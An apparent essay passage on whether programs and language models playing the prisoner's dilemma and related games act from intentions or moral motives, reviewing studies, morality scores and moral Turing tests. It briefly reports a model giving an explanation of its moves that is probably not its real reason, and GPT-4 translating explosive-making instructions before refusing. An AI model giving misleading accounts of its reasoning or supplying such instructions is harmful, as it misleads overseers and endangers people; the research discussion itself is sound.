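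Without retaliation, the estimate for defecting would be higher than the one for cooperating. Retaliation therefore explains why the program learned to cooperate, but the program may not now be trying to avoid it. If we replace Tit for Tat with Always Cooperate and switch off learning, the estimates stay the same and the program goes on cooperating, so it fails the test. If we leave learning on, the program occasionally defects, meets no retaliation, and eventually defects all the time, so it passes.

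People also keep habits after the original reason for them is gone. A man who learned table manners because his grandmother scolded him may keep them long after her death. Fear of being scolded explains how he got the habit, but he isn't now trying to avoid a scolding. This suggests testing the program with learning off to find out why it makes its present moves, because with learning on we are testing the program together with its training process.

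Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural version to programs that learned CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a program trained on that version, it still ran to the end. The program therefore did not intend to get the coin or, since nobody checked every combination of outcomes, getting the coin was at least not a sufficient reason by itself. Another program, trained with coins in many places, collected them wherever they were and did not head for the end when a coin was right in front of it.

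A similar experiment could settle the matter for the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers could train a program against many partners, some of which retaliate and some of which always cooperate, and give it a signal that is on when the partner always cooperates. They would then switch off learning. If the program cooperates only with partners that retaliate, its cooperation depends on whether it will be repaid in kind. A sceptic could reply that the program has merely learned a longer rule, "defect when the signal is on". To test this, the researchers could change the payoffs so that exploiting a partner no longer earns more than cooperating. A program that works out consequences from the payoffs would start cooperating with the partners that always cooperate, while one that had only learned the longer rule would keep defecting.

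### Language models that state their reasons

A language model can explain its moves, which seems to make the question easier. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments in which small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now well out of date, played against one another and against hand-written strategies. Before each move, the model received the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after each round. The researchers told the model to maximise its total score and to give its reasons before moving. They collected nearly 32,000 explanations.

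By changing the chance of ending, they also changed how much a player could gain from being repaid. The table compares the models' cooperation rates with the expected points against Grudger, ignoring the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds a match:

| Chance of ending after each round | Points for always cooperating | Points for always defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
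|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

This reverses the guaranteed-outcome test by removing the prospect of repayment instead of guaranteeing it. Google's Gemini almost stopped cooperating when repayment became unlikely, as we would expect if it had been cooperating to be repaid. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini never defected first in the 75% tournament, although defecting would have earned more. One explanation it produced included the 75% chance of ending, followed by the claim that cooperating "could foster trust". If building trust had been its real reason, it should have cooperated less when games were likely to end sooner. It didn't, so that explanation of its behaviour is probably wrong.

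Payne and Alloui-Cros nevertheless conclude that the models' explanations are part of how they decide. A model writes the explanation first, so its move can depend on what it has written. The explanations also vary with the moves. When a partner had just defected, the OpenAI models retaliated 76% of the time if their explanation discussed the partner's strategy, and never if it didn't. The most interesting evidence is a mistake Gemini made in the 75% tournament. It once calculated that a match would last four rounds on average, when the right figure is 1.33, and it cooperated. With the right figure it would probably have defected, as it nearly always did.

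None of this evidence is conclusive. A model that was already going to retaliate would naturally write about its partner's behaviour, so the correlation could arise even if the explanation had no effect on the move. The mistake is better evidence, but it is a single case, and a tendency to cooperate might have produced both the wrong figure and the move. The same explanation praises Tit for Tat as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", so part of it may be repeated from Axelrod.

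Researchers could test whether a model's written reasons affect its moves by editing the explanation before the model chooses. For example, they could change the four rounds in Gemini's explanation to 1.33 and see whether it defects. If the moves followed such edits across many cases, the written reasons would be among the real ones, but if the moves stayed the same whatever the explanation said, the written reasons would have no effect on them. Payne and Alloui-Cros compared the models' explanations with their moves but didn't make such edits.

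In a few demonstrations with GPT-4, Ward and colleagues tested whether the model would change its behaviour once its goal had been met. They told it to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana and carried on if the user mentioned an apple. In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it first needed to get the user to say "monkey", and it moved on to "banana" once the user had done so. The model's stated reason correctly predicted what would change its behaviour, which is better evidence of an intention than a plausible explanation alone.

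One of their demonstrations shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read literally, the behavioural version implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it stopped when he said he already knew how. More likely, the added sentence made the instructions' purpose clearer or increased the weight the model gave to avoiding harm.

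A guarantee of repayment could have a similar effect. Telling a model that its partner will cooperate whatever happens also tells it that the partner is defenceless, so exploiting the partner may seem unkind. If the model defects anyway, we have good evidence that it had been cooperating to be repaid. If it keeps cooperating, we can't be sure whether repayment was never its reason or we have given it a new one. Testers could reduce the problem by telling the model that the partner is a script and that nobody benefits from its points.

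### Disagreements that would remain

Suppose a language model passes all these tests: it defects when repayment is guaranteed, it gives that as its reason, and editing the reason changes its move. An interpretivist would have little reason left to deny that it intended to be repaid. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. Researchers could test for such a representation by looking inside a model for a state that tracks how likely the partner is to retaliate, then altering that state to see whether the move changes.

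Others would be unmoved. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that it can't plausibly have them. If they are right, the model hasn't stated a reason. A milder view compares language models to photocopiers and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view against the objection that models produce new text, arguing that such text may inherit its meaning from the human writing behind it. But they argue that the view has more trouble with cases where a model seems to refer to something new.

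Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing* that people speak for reasons even though their utterances come from neural mechanisms. The fact that a model's explanations also come from a mechanism is therefore not enough to show that it lacks intentions. But someone who thinks that intending requires consciousness, or thoughts with a meaning of their own, can accept every experimental result described here and still say that the model only behaves as if it had an intention. More games wouldn't change their mind, because both sides expect the model to play the same way.

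Anyone who accepts that passing the guaranteed-outcome test is enough to show intention cannot excuse the Bayesian player, or a language model that passes the test, from moral judgement on the ground that it has no intentions.

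## Whether a record of moves is enough to judge by

In the Axelrod library's four-player example, Tit for Tat and Grudger get identical scores because none of their partners defects and then goes back to cooperating.

Suppose a fifth program joins that defects in round 3 and cooperates in every other round, whatever its partner does. Its ten-round matches with the two programs go like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
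|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth program | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit for Tat's replies | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Grudger's replies | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |

Tit for Tat cooperates in 9 rounds, and it and its partner finish with 29 points each. Grudger cooperates in only 3 rounds and finishes with 41 points to its partner's 11. If all five programs play ten-round matches against one another and against copies of themselves, Tit for Tat scores 0.59 under eigenmoses and 0.53 under eigenjesus, while Grudger scores 0.48 and 0.45. Grudger follows the same unforgiving rule with or without the fifth program, so the gap between its score and Tit for Tat's depends on which programs are in the tournament.

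A single match reveals very little of a program's strategy. In a ten-round match, a program with a fixed rule needs one instruction for the opening round, one for each of the 2 moves its partner could have made before round two, one for each of the 4 possible sequences before round three, and so on up to 512 sequences before round ten. That makes 1,023 instructions, of which one match shows 10. Seeing them all would take 512 matches against carefully chosen partners. A 200-round match requires about 10⁶⁰ instructions, too many for any tournament to test. The record is therefore good evidence of how a program treated the partners it met, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat others.

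We can solve this problem for a short program by reading its code, but another problem remains even when we know the whole strategy. Two people might both play Tit for Tat, one because she thinks it fair and the other because he expects to benefit. They make the same move after every possible history, so no partner could tell them apart by their moves in this game.

### Why a partner's motives matter

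If the two people always do the same thing, it isn't obvious why anyone should care about the difference. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give an answer that doesn't assume any moral theory. They start by observing that we are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and wary of one who first asks how many pages it has.

Their envelope game has two players, and each round has four steps:

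1. Player 1 receives an envelope containing the size of that round's temptation to defect, which is low with probability *p* and high otherwise.
2. Player 1 chooses whether to look inside.
3. Player 1 cooperates or defects.
4. Player 2, who has seen both choices, either leaves or stays. If player 2 stays, another round follows with probability *w*.

Cooperation earns player 1 *a* and benefits player 2. Defection earns player 1 more, either *c*L or *c*H depending on the temptation, and harms player 2. The harm is so large that player 2 would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

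Suppose player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 looks. Cooperating without looking is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, if

*a* / (1 − *w*) ≥ *p* *c*L + (1 − *p*) *c*H

The left side is what player 1 can expect from cooperating for as long as the game lasts. The right side is the average temptation. If player 2 instead ignores looking and leaves only after a defection, player 1 will cooperate every time only if

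*a* / (1 − *w*) ≥ *c*H

This condition is harder to satisfy, because a player who has looked knows when the temptation is highest. In cases that fall between the two conditions, only a player who doesn't look can be relied on.

Some numbers make the difference easier to see. Let cooperation earn each player 1 point, let the temptation be 2 points nine times out of ten and 20 points otherwise, let a defection cost player 2 20 points, and let *w* be 0.9. Player 1 can then expect these totals:

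| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 leaves after a look | Player 2 leaves only after a defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 10 | 10 |
| Look, and cooperate anyway | 1 | 10 |
| Look, and cooperate only if the temptation is low | 2.9 | 15.3 |
| Always defect | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If player 2 tolerates looking, player 1 does best by looking and waiting for the big temptation, and player 2 loses 5.8 points on average. If player 2 won't tolerate looking, player 1 does best by never looking, and player 2 gains 10 points.

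There is a 59% chance that the first five envelopes all contain the low temptation. In that case, the opportunist and the player who never looks will both have cooperated all five times. Anyone who saw only their moves would rate them equally, but the opportunist will defect when the temptation is high.

Hoffman and colleagues also simulated the evolution of these strategies, starting from thousands of random mixtures. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking, so the habit can take hold without anyone working out the argument for it. Others settled on defection, which is also always an equilibrium.

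The model assumes that nobody can secretly look at the costs. Hoffman and colleagues defend this by pointing out that people weighing costs often hesitate or ask revealing questions. That is plausible for a colleague asked to proofread a paper, but less so for a patient swindler. The model also explains only why it is useful to know people's motives. Kant thought that an act has worth because it is done from duty, and he would not have accepted that we care about duty because dutiful people make reliable partners.

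Tit for Tat never looks at the payoffs, so temptation can't change its moves. A program that calculates its expected points before each move looks every time. Applied to these programs, the argument has the odd result that we should be wary of the second, even though it has a much better claim to intentions. But Always Defect doesn't look either, so not looking isn't a virtue by itself. Hoffman and colleagues say that we want politicians to weigh the harm to us, such as deaths in a war, and to ignore the harm to their own careers, whereas Tit for Tat ignores both.

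### Raising the cost of helping

An observer who can't see whether a player looks may still be able to change the temptation and watch what the player does. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, propose testing artificial agents this way. Their example is a man who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. If we asked him why he volunteers, he might lie or not know. We would learn more by sending the date to work somewhere else, or making the shifts longer, and seeing whether he still turns up.

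The idea has a long history in research on animals. In one kind of experiment, a rat has to press a lever 2 times for a reward, then 4, then 8, and so on, and the point at which it gives up measures how much it wants the reward. Mao and colleagues adapt this to moral motives. They say that one individual behaves more morally than another if it meets two criteria:

- Its morally relevant behaviour is less sensitive to rising costs.
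- Its morally neutral behaviour still adapts to rising costs.

The second criterion rules out individuals that are simply stubborn. A volunteer who never cuts back on any activity, however demanding, hasn't shown particular concern for the charity.

They tried the test on learning programs in a simulated orchard. A tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and can eat both red and yellow fruit, but it can't tell the colours apart. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. Helping occurs when the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks it and drops it, and the short agent eats it.

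To help, the tall agent has to cross a desert between the red fruit and the yellow, and it can't eat while it crosses. The researchers trained the agents with deserts of width 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15, then stopped the learning and tested them at widths 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20. Every test width except zero was new, and the widest deserts were wider than any the agents had crossed in training.

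What differed between the three tall agents was a term in their reward:

reward = own fruit − β × (own recent rewards − short agent's recent rewards)

The subtraction applies only when the tall agent is ahead. The larger β is, the more the tall agent loses by doing much better than its partner. Agent A had a β of 0.75, agent B 0.5 and agent C 0.25.

Agent A helped more than agent B as the desert widened, and agent C stopped helping altogether once helping required a sacrifice. This ranking matches the strength of the concern that the researchers built into each agent, which is some evidence that the test measures what it should. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained only one tall agent at each setting, so some of the difference between A and B could be due to chance in training.

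Mao and colleagues tested only the first criterion, and they write that they can't yet conclude anything about these agents' moral cognition. Agent A may just be inflexible. They suspect that if they removed the short agent, the tall agents would probably not understand the difference and would keep crossing the desert to drop fruit. That behavior would be a habit, and it would be a mistake to call it kindness.

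The second criterion also stops the test from rating the programs in Axelrod's tournaments too highly. If we raised the reward for exploiting a partner from 5 points to 5,000, Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat would play as before, so they are incorruptible by the first criterion. But they ignore every other loss too, and the prisoner's dilemma offers no morally neutral choice that could show otherwise.

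A simple program could pass both parts by ignoring the cost of any task labelled as helping and otherwise taking the cheapest option. Nobody would say that such a program helps for the right reasons, since it would ignore the cost of anything with that label. Testers could catch it by attaching the label to a pointless task, but only if they thought to try that.

Continuing to help as the sacrifice grows is an imperfect sign of good motives, even in people. A father who spends his family's rent on a stranger's holiday is not more moral than one who declines. Mao and colleagues allow that a sincere volunteer will also cut back eventually, and their criteria only compare individuals. But when the sacrifice is large enough, the better person may be the one who stops helping.

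### Morality scores for language models

Language models give testers more to work with, since a model can read a description of what is at stake. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, used this to set moral considerations against profit. They had nine models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pool. Each game came in a neutral version and in three moral versions:

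- *Contractual reporting*: two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them.
- *Privacy protection*: two companies train language models and can gain an advantage by using people's private data.
- *Green production*: two companies sell a cleaning product as environmentally safe and can save money by making it harmful.

One round of the green version has 88 customers. If both companies use the safe formula, they get 44 each. If only one does, it gets 22 and its rival gets 66. If both use the harmful formula, journalists find out and each company gets 30.

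Half of the main runs paired the model with a partner that always cooperated and half with one that always defected. In some runs a company that earned less than 20 in any month went bankrupt. The researchers gave the models no explicit goal. A model's morality score in the prisoner's dilemma is the share of rounds in which it cooperated, which Singer-Clark calls the cooperation rate. In the public goods game, the score is the average share of its money that the model contributed.

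The last column shows how closely each model's move matched its partner's previous one, which Backmann and colleagues measured separately:

| Model | Morality score, neutral version | Morality score, moral versions | Match with partner's last move, moral versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.1% |
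| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 55.6% |

Every model cooperated more when the game had a moral setting, even though the incentives were much the same. The models cooperated less when there was a risk of bankruptcy. Rewording the instructions changed the scores of the two models tested by only about 2 percentage points on average. Developers have since replaced all nine models with much more capable ones, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

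Backmann and colleagues conclude that no model behaved morally throughout, which is a strange standard for some of the runs. Tit for Tat would score only a little over 50% in long games, because half of its partners always defect, while Always Cooperate would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded to its partners most and came third. GPT-4o mini came first, and its moves matched its partners' close to 50% of the time, as Always Cooperate's would.

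This ranking is hard to defend in the contract version. Suppose a model earns 93 in a month and reports all of it, while its partner reports nothing. The pool is split equally, so the model keeps 46.5 and gives the other 46.5 to a partner who is breaking the contract. If it does this every month, its morality score is 100%. Many people would say that the model no longer owes its partner the money, and Backmann and colleagues ask whether one partner's breach justifies the other's. But withholding the money would still lower the model's score.

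In the privacy and green versions, the same score makes much more sense. The victims there are the users and the environment, and a rival's pollution is no excuse for adding to it. So a score of 60% can reflect very different conduct in different versions, depending on who gets hurt. With fewer than 80 customers, a company that uses the safe formula against a polluting rival also earns less than 20 and goes bankrupt, but the score treats refusing to use the formula in that situation like any other defection.

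The score also leaves out the models' reasons, although the researchers had them. GPT-4o's explanation for one decision to use private data was that doing so could be "strategically advantageous". If it had respected privacy to avoid a scandal, it would have earned the same credit as if it had done so for the users' sake. In an appendix, Backmann and colleagues say that they don't interpret the models' behaviour as "evidence of genuine moral reasoning or intent". That caution is right, but more people will probably see a number called a morality score than will read the appendix.

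### Putting the morality in the reward

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant and colleagues train programs on moral rewards instead of scoring their moves afterwards. One learner's reward is the sum of both players' points. Another is penalized whenever it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. Others get a reward for equal results or for cooperating at all.

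With Axelrod's payoffs, the two players' points add up to 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating makes the sum larger whatever the partner does, so the learner rewarded for the sum should end up cooperating even with Always Defect. The penalty for betraying cooperators favors neither move after the partner has defected, so a learner with that penalty might come to play like Tit for Tat, like Always Cooperate or like something in between. Equality is a worse guide, because two players who always defect are perfectly equal, with 1 point each.

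According to Backmann and colleagues' summary of the research, moral training of this kind can encourage cooperation but may also make models easier for selfish players to exploit. This is because the sum of points counts an exploiter's gains as much as anyone else's.

Because the researchers chose the rewards, we know more about why these programs behave as they do than we could learn from any record of their moves. The learner that gets the sum of both players' points and the learner that gets a bonus for cooperating will both cooperate in every round, and they would get the same score in a tournament. To tell them apart, we could raise the points for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 8 and let both keep learning. Against Always Cooperate, defection would then produce 8 points in total and cooperation only 6, so the first learner should begin to defect, while the second should keep cooperating.

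Whether either learner has a moral reason is a separate question. The first learner's table contains estimates of a total that includes the partner's points, but nothing in the table marks those points as someone else's. The table would look the same if the researchers had described the extra points as the learner's own bonus. The design of the experiment reflects concern for others, but a critic can argue that the learner itself has none.

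### The case against a moral Turing test

Some philosophers have suggested testing machines for morality the way Turing proposed testing them for thought. In a moral Turing test, judges compare a machine's moral answers or actions with a person's, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that such a test rewards imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges or by reaching acceptable answers through poor reasoning. Human beings are also a poor standard, because a machine that can behave better than a typical person could pass without doing so.

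The test looks even weaker in a tournament. Suppose the judge sees only a list of moves, and the person has decided to play Tit for Tat, as the program does. The two lists will be identical, so the program passes, although it understands fairness no better than before. If the person gets bored and makes a mistake in round 140, the program may fail because the judge recognizes it by its consistency.

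Something like this may have happened in a real experiment. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, without saying who had written which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every quality, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. When then asked which evaluations came from a computer, they did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed the test, possibly because the higher quality of its evaluations gave it away.

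Another weakness of the moral Turing test is that most versions test only talk. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that it doesn't matter how well someone discusses right and wrong if they don't act on it. Programs like Grudger can act but can't discuss anything. A language model can do both, so testers can compare what it says with what it does.

*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) argues that passing a behavioural test would be sufficient to show that a machine can act morally, while failing would show nothing. GPT-4's failure therefore doesn't show that it can't act morally. But the argument doesn't answer Arnold and Scheutz's main worry, that machines could pass by imitation, because a sufficient test must fail those machines.

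Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with verification. They say a designer should build a system so that others can follow how it decides, with its norms explicitly represented, and then check that the system will keep to them. Part of this is very easy for Tit for Tat, which defects only if its stored move is D. The stored move starts as C, and only a defection by the partner can change it to D. This proves that Tit for Tat will never defect first against any partner, including those it hasn't played, whereas no number of matches could prove it.

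Tit for Tat passes this check without representing any norm, so it meets only half of what Arnold and Scheutz ask for. Language models are much harder to verify, because nobody can yet read their rules off billions of learned numbers. Verification also doesn't determine which norms to check. We could verify just as easily that Grudger never forgives, but we would still have to decide whether that is a fault.

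### Competence and performance

When nobody can verify a system, the alternative is a more demanding behavioural test. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it on a given occasion.

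A cooperation rate measures performance, and so would correct answers to ethical puzzles, however many, if the model had seen similar puzzles during training. According to UAB, one co-author's university, the researchers argue that evidence of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". The reasoning in the envelope game is similar, in that a partner's reasons matter because they help predict what the partner will do in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

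*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the three difficulties that Haas and colleagues see in testing for competence:

- The *facsimile problem* is that a model may be reproducing patterns from its training data when it appears to be reasoning about a moral question.
- *Moral multidimensionality* means that the right answer depends on many considerations at once, some of them not moral ones.
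- *Pluralism* means that people disagree about morality, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints without holding any of them steadily.

They recommend combining confirmatory tests, which look for signs of competence, with adversarial tests, which try to expose its absence. In the prisoner's dilemma, an adversarial test could change one thing that matters morally and one that doesn't. The tester might tell a player that its partner's last defection was accidental, or that the partner has a long nose. A competent player would take the first into account and ignore the second. Tit for Tat fails because it ignores both. Aaronson's persecuting majority would fail by responding to the morally irrelevant detail.

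*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), reviewed in MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, reports two experiments. On standard ethical cases, the models generally did better than people with no training in ethics, and GPT-4o led on four of five measures. The researchers then wrote new cases that buried the morally important facts among irrelevant details. On these, several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to pick out what mattered fell sharply. The standard cases had apparently made the task easier by mentioning little except what was relevant.

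In a later paper, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) describe their findings as more optimistic about the models than most earlier work. They built 1,000 cases by a fixed procedure and added distractions, such as irrelevant details and earlier chat messages, after checking that these left the moral content unchanged. Because they knew the right features in advance, they didn't need people's answers as a baseline or another model as a judge. They tested moral sensitivity, meaning the ability to notice the relevant features and act on them, and a model could be good at that and still weigh the features badly.

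*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tests the argument a model gives for its verdict by challenging each step, on the assumption that imitated reasoning should break down under such questioning. This would catch a model that had only memorised its conclusions, but it might miss one that had also learned how people defend them. It might also fail a decent person who is bad at arguing, such as Huckleberry Finn, who would have lost any debate about whether to turn Jim in.

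Each of these tests rules out some simple way of getting the right answer but leaves room for a more elaborate one. If a programmer added a few lines to Tit for Tat to excuse things like accidents, we would naturally say the program was faking. The wider the range of new cases a program handles correctly, the harder this is to say. A list of exceptions has gaps, as in Véliz's vaccination example, so the program would need some general way of identifying what matters.

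At that point, people who think competence means responding to the right considerations will say the program has it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that if moral competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it. More cases wouldn't settle that disagreement. Looking inside the model might settle part of it. But according to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, researchers can trace some causes of a smaller model's outputs but can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important facts.

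## How people judge machine players

People who refuse to judge Tit for Tat because it has no intentions are relying at least partly on the ordinary practice of judging people by what they meant to do. Researchers can measure how much this practice depends on intention by changing who or what makes a move while keeping its payoffs the same, but this does not show whether the practice is right.

### Moves that nobody chose

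Many of these experiments use the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. Even so, *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey et al., 2003) reports that people refuse offers of about 20% of the sum roughly half the time.

*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) compared offers from a person with offers from a random device. Responders were more willing to accept a small share from the device. This suggests that people often refuse low offers to punish the proposer, and not only because they dislike getting less.

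Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, find two weaknesses in Blount's design. The responders who faced a human proposer also had to decide what they would propose themselves, while those who faced the random device did not. In one treatment, the experimenters made the offers that participants believed came from other people.

Falk and colleagues avoided both problems in an experiment with 112 students in Zurich. Two players, A and B, start with 12 points each, worth one Swiss franc per point. A can take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, and the experimenters triple anything A gives. B can then reward A by handing over points or punish A by spending them. Each point B spends on punishment takes three from A. B states in advance how they will respond to every move A could make.

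In one treatment, A chose the move. In the other, an experimenter came to B's desk and rolled two ten-sided dice to determine A's move. The dice produced each move about as often as human players had chosen it in an earlier experiment, so B had no reason to resent the dice for being harsher than a person. The table shows how many points A gained or lost on average through B's response:

| A's move | When A chose it | When the dice chose it |
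|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Takes 3 | −4.70 | −2.26 |
| Gives 3 | 2.64 | −0.30 |
| Gives 6 | 6.55 | 1.39 |

Across all moves, each extra point of generosity improved B's response by about 1.2 points when A chose the move and by 0.3 when dice decided it. All 33 Bs in the first group spent or gave away points in response to at least some moves. Of the 23 Bs who faced the dice, 30% never did, but 39% still rewarded or punished A for the roll. Because B answered in advance, the experiment may understate how annoyed people are when the dice actually go against them, which would make the difference between the treatments look too large.

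Falk and colleagues conclude that people respond to both intentions and outcomes. *When Fairness Matters* (Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak, 2023) likewise found, in an ultimatum experiment without deception, that participants rejected unequal offers more often than equal ones even when a lottery had assigned the offers.

These leftover reactions aren't necessarily moral judgements. After A takes 6 points, A has 18 and B has 6. B may pay to narrow the gap simply because B dislikes being so far behind, without thinking that A did anything wrong. The response to the dice is therefore weak evidence that people judge conduct that nobody intended.

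People also consider what the other player could have done instead. In an earlier experiment that Falk and colleagues describe, proposers could keep 8 points and offer 2, or choose one alternative. Responders refused the 2 points 44% of the time when the alternative was an equal split, but only 9% when the alternative was to keep all 10.

It isn't clear what else a program could have done. A spectator who knows only the rules of the game may react as if Tit for Tat had chosen not to cooperate. One who has read the code has more reason to treat the move like a roll of the dice. But the comparison with dice is imperfect, because Rapoport chose Tit for Tat's rule, and a partner who dislikes the rule can complain to him.

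### Punishing a partner and leaving one

Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, separated what a player tried to do from what happened. They had 117 students play in pairs. In each pair, a Roller divided $4 by choosing one of two dice to roll. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of giving the Roller all $4 and a one-third chance of splitting it equally. The fair die reversed these chances, so a Roller could choose it and still get all $4.

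The other player, the Responder, decided how to react to each combination of die and result. Some Responders could add up to $2 to the Roller's earnings or subtract up to $2, at no cost to themselves. Others could keep the same Roller for a second round or switch to a new one. The table shows how many Responders took each factor into account (some considered both):

| | Adding or subtracting money | Staying or switching |
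|---|---|---|
| **Which die the Roller chose** | 14 of 31 | 24 of 31 |
| **How the die landed** | 14 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
| **Neither** | 12 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Luck mattered as much as choice when Responders rewarded or punished, and much less when they decided whether to leave. This difference in how much luck mattered is not statistically significant among all 62 Responders, but it becomes significant if we leave out those who ignored both factors, or if we add the Rollers' answers about what they would have done as Responders.

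The decisions about leaving are easy to justify, because once the Responder knows which die the Roller chose, the result of the first roll doesn't help predict the next one. A Roller who uses the same die again will earn the Responder an average of $1.33 with the fair die and $0.67 with the selfish one.

Punishment for bad luck is harder to explain. Martin and Cushman suggest that punishment evolved to teach others to behave better, and that punishing even an accident can teach, because the person may not realise they are causing harm. In this experiment there was nothing to teach, since a Roller who chose the fair die had already done the best thing available. Martin and Cushman think a usually useful impulse misfired.

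"Intention" in this experiment means only the choice of die, which is much less than most philosophers mean by the word. Programs have something similar, since in a tournament with random errors, Tit for Tat may output a cooperative move that the tournament software changes to a defection. A partner who knew this could excuse the defection without supposing that Tit for Tat had meant well. The move would still count as a defection in a cooperation matrix built from the moves as played.

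Earlier research that Martin and Cushman discuss poses more of a problem for people who want to judge programs. It found that judgements of whether an act was wrong or permissible depend almost entirely on intention, while judgements about blame and punishment also depend on the outcome. Floridi and Sanders consider mental states only when they ask about responsibility, but people seem, if anything, to give intention more weight when they evaluate the act. Floridi and Sanders could fairly reply that these were judgements about people, whose intentions may be good or bad, so they don't show how anyone would judge an agent with no intentions.

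### Unfair offers from a computer

Sanfey and colleagues used the ultimatum game to compare human and computer proposers. They introduced each of 19 participants to ten people, then scanned the participants' brains while they responded to offers. Each participant played ten rounds with these people and ten with a computer, with $10 to split in each round. Half the offers were equal splits, and the others gave the participant $1, $2 or $3. The researchers had fixed all the offers beforehand, so the supposedly human offers were identical to the computer's.

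The participants accepted every equal split, but they refused offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. The anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, was also more active when an unfair offer seemed to come from a person. Sanfey and colleagues think this reflects a stronger emotional reaction. The insula also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, so its activity alone doesn't prove that the participants were angry. The refusals are better evidence of anger, because the participants gave up money by refusing.

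The refusals fit the view that people resent only intended unfairness. A simpler explanation is that refusing a computer's offer punishes nobody. In the Zurich experiment, A was always a person with money at stake, whether or not A chose the move. Sanfey and colleagues replaced a proposer who had intentions and a stake in the money with a computer that had neither, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

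### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments on whether people give machines any credit for cooperating. Nearly 2,000 participants played against either another person or what the researchers called an AI agent.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Of the second players who got to decide, 75% chose the equal division when the first player was a person, and 34% did when it was the AI agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated with a person and 36% with the AI agent.

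Participants cooperated less with the machine, but not because they expected it to cheat them. In the Trust game, 79% of second players had expected a human partner to cooperate, and 83% had expected an AI agent to. Wanting to beat the machine was not their main reason either. In a game where defecting against a cooperator would have put them ahead of their partner but earned them fewer points, they cooperated 86% of the time with people and 80% with the AI agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

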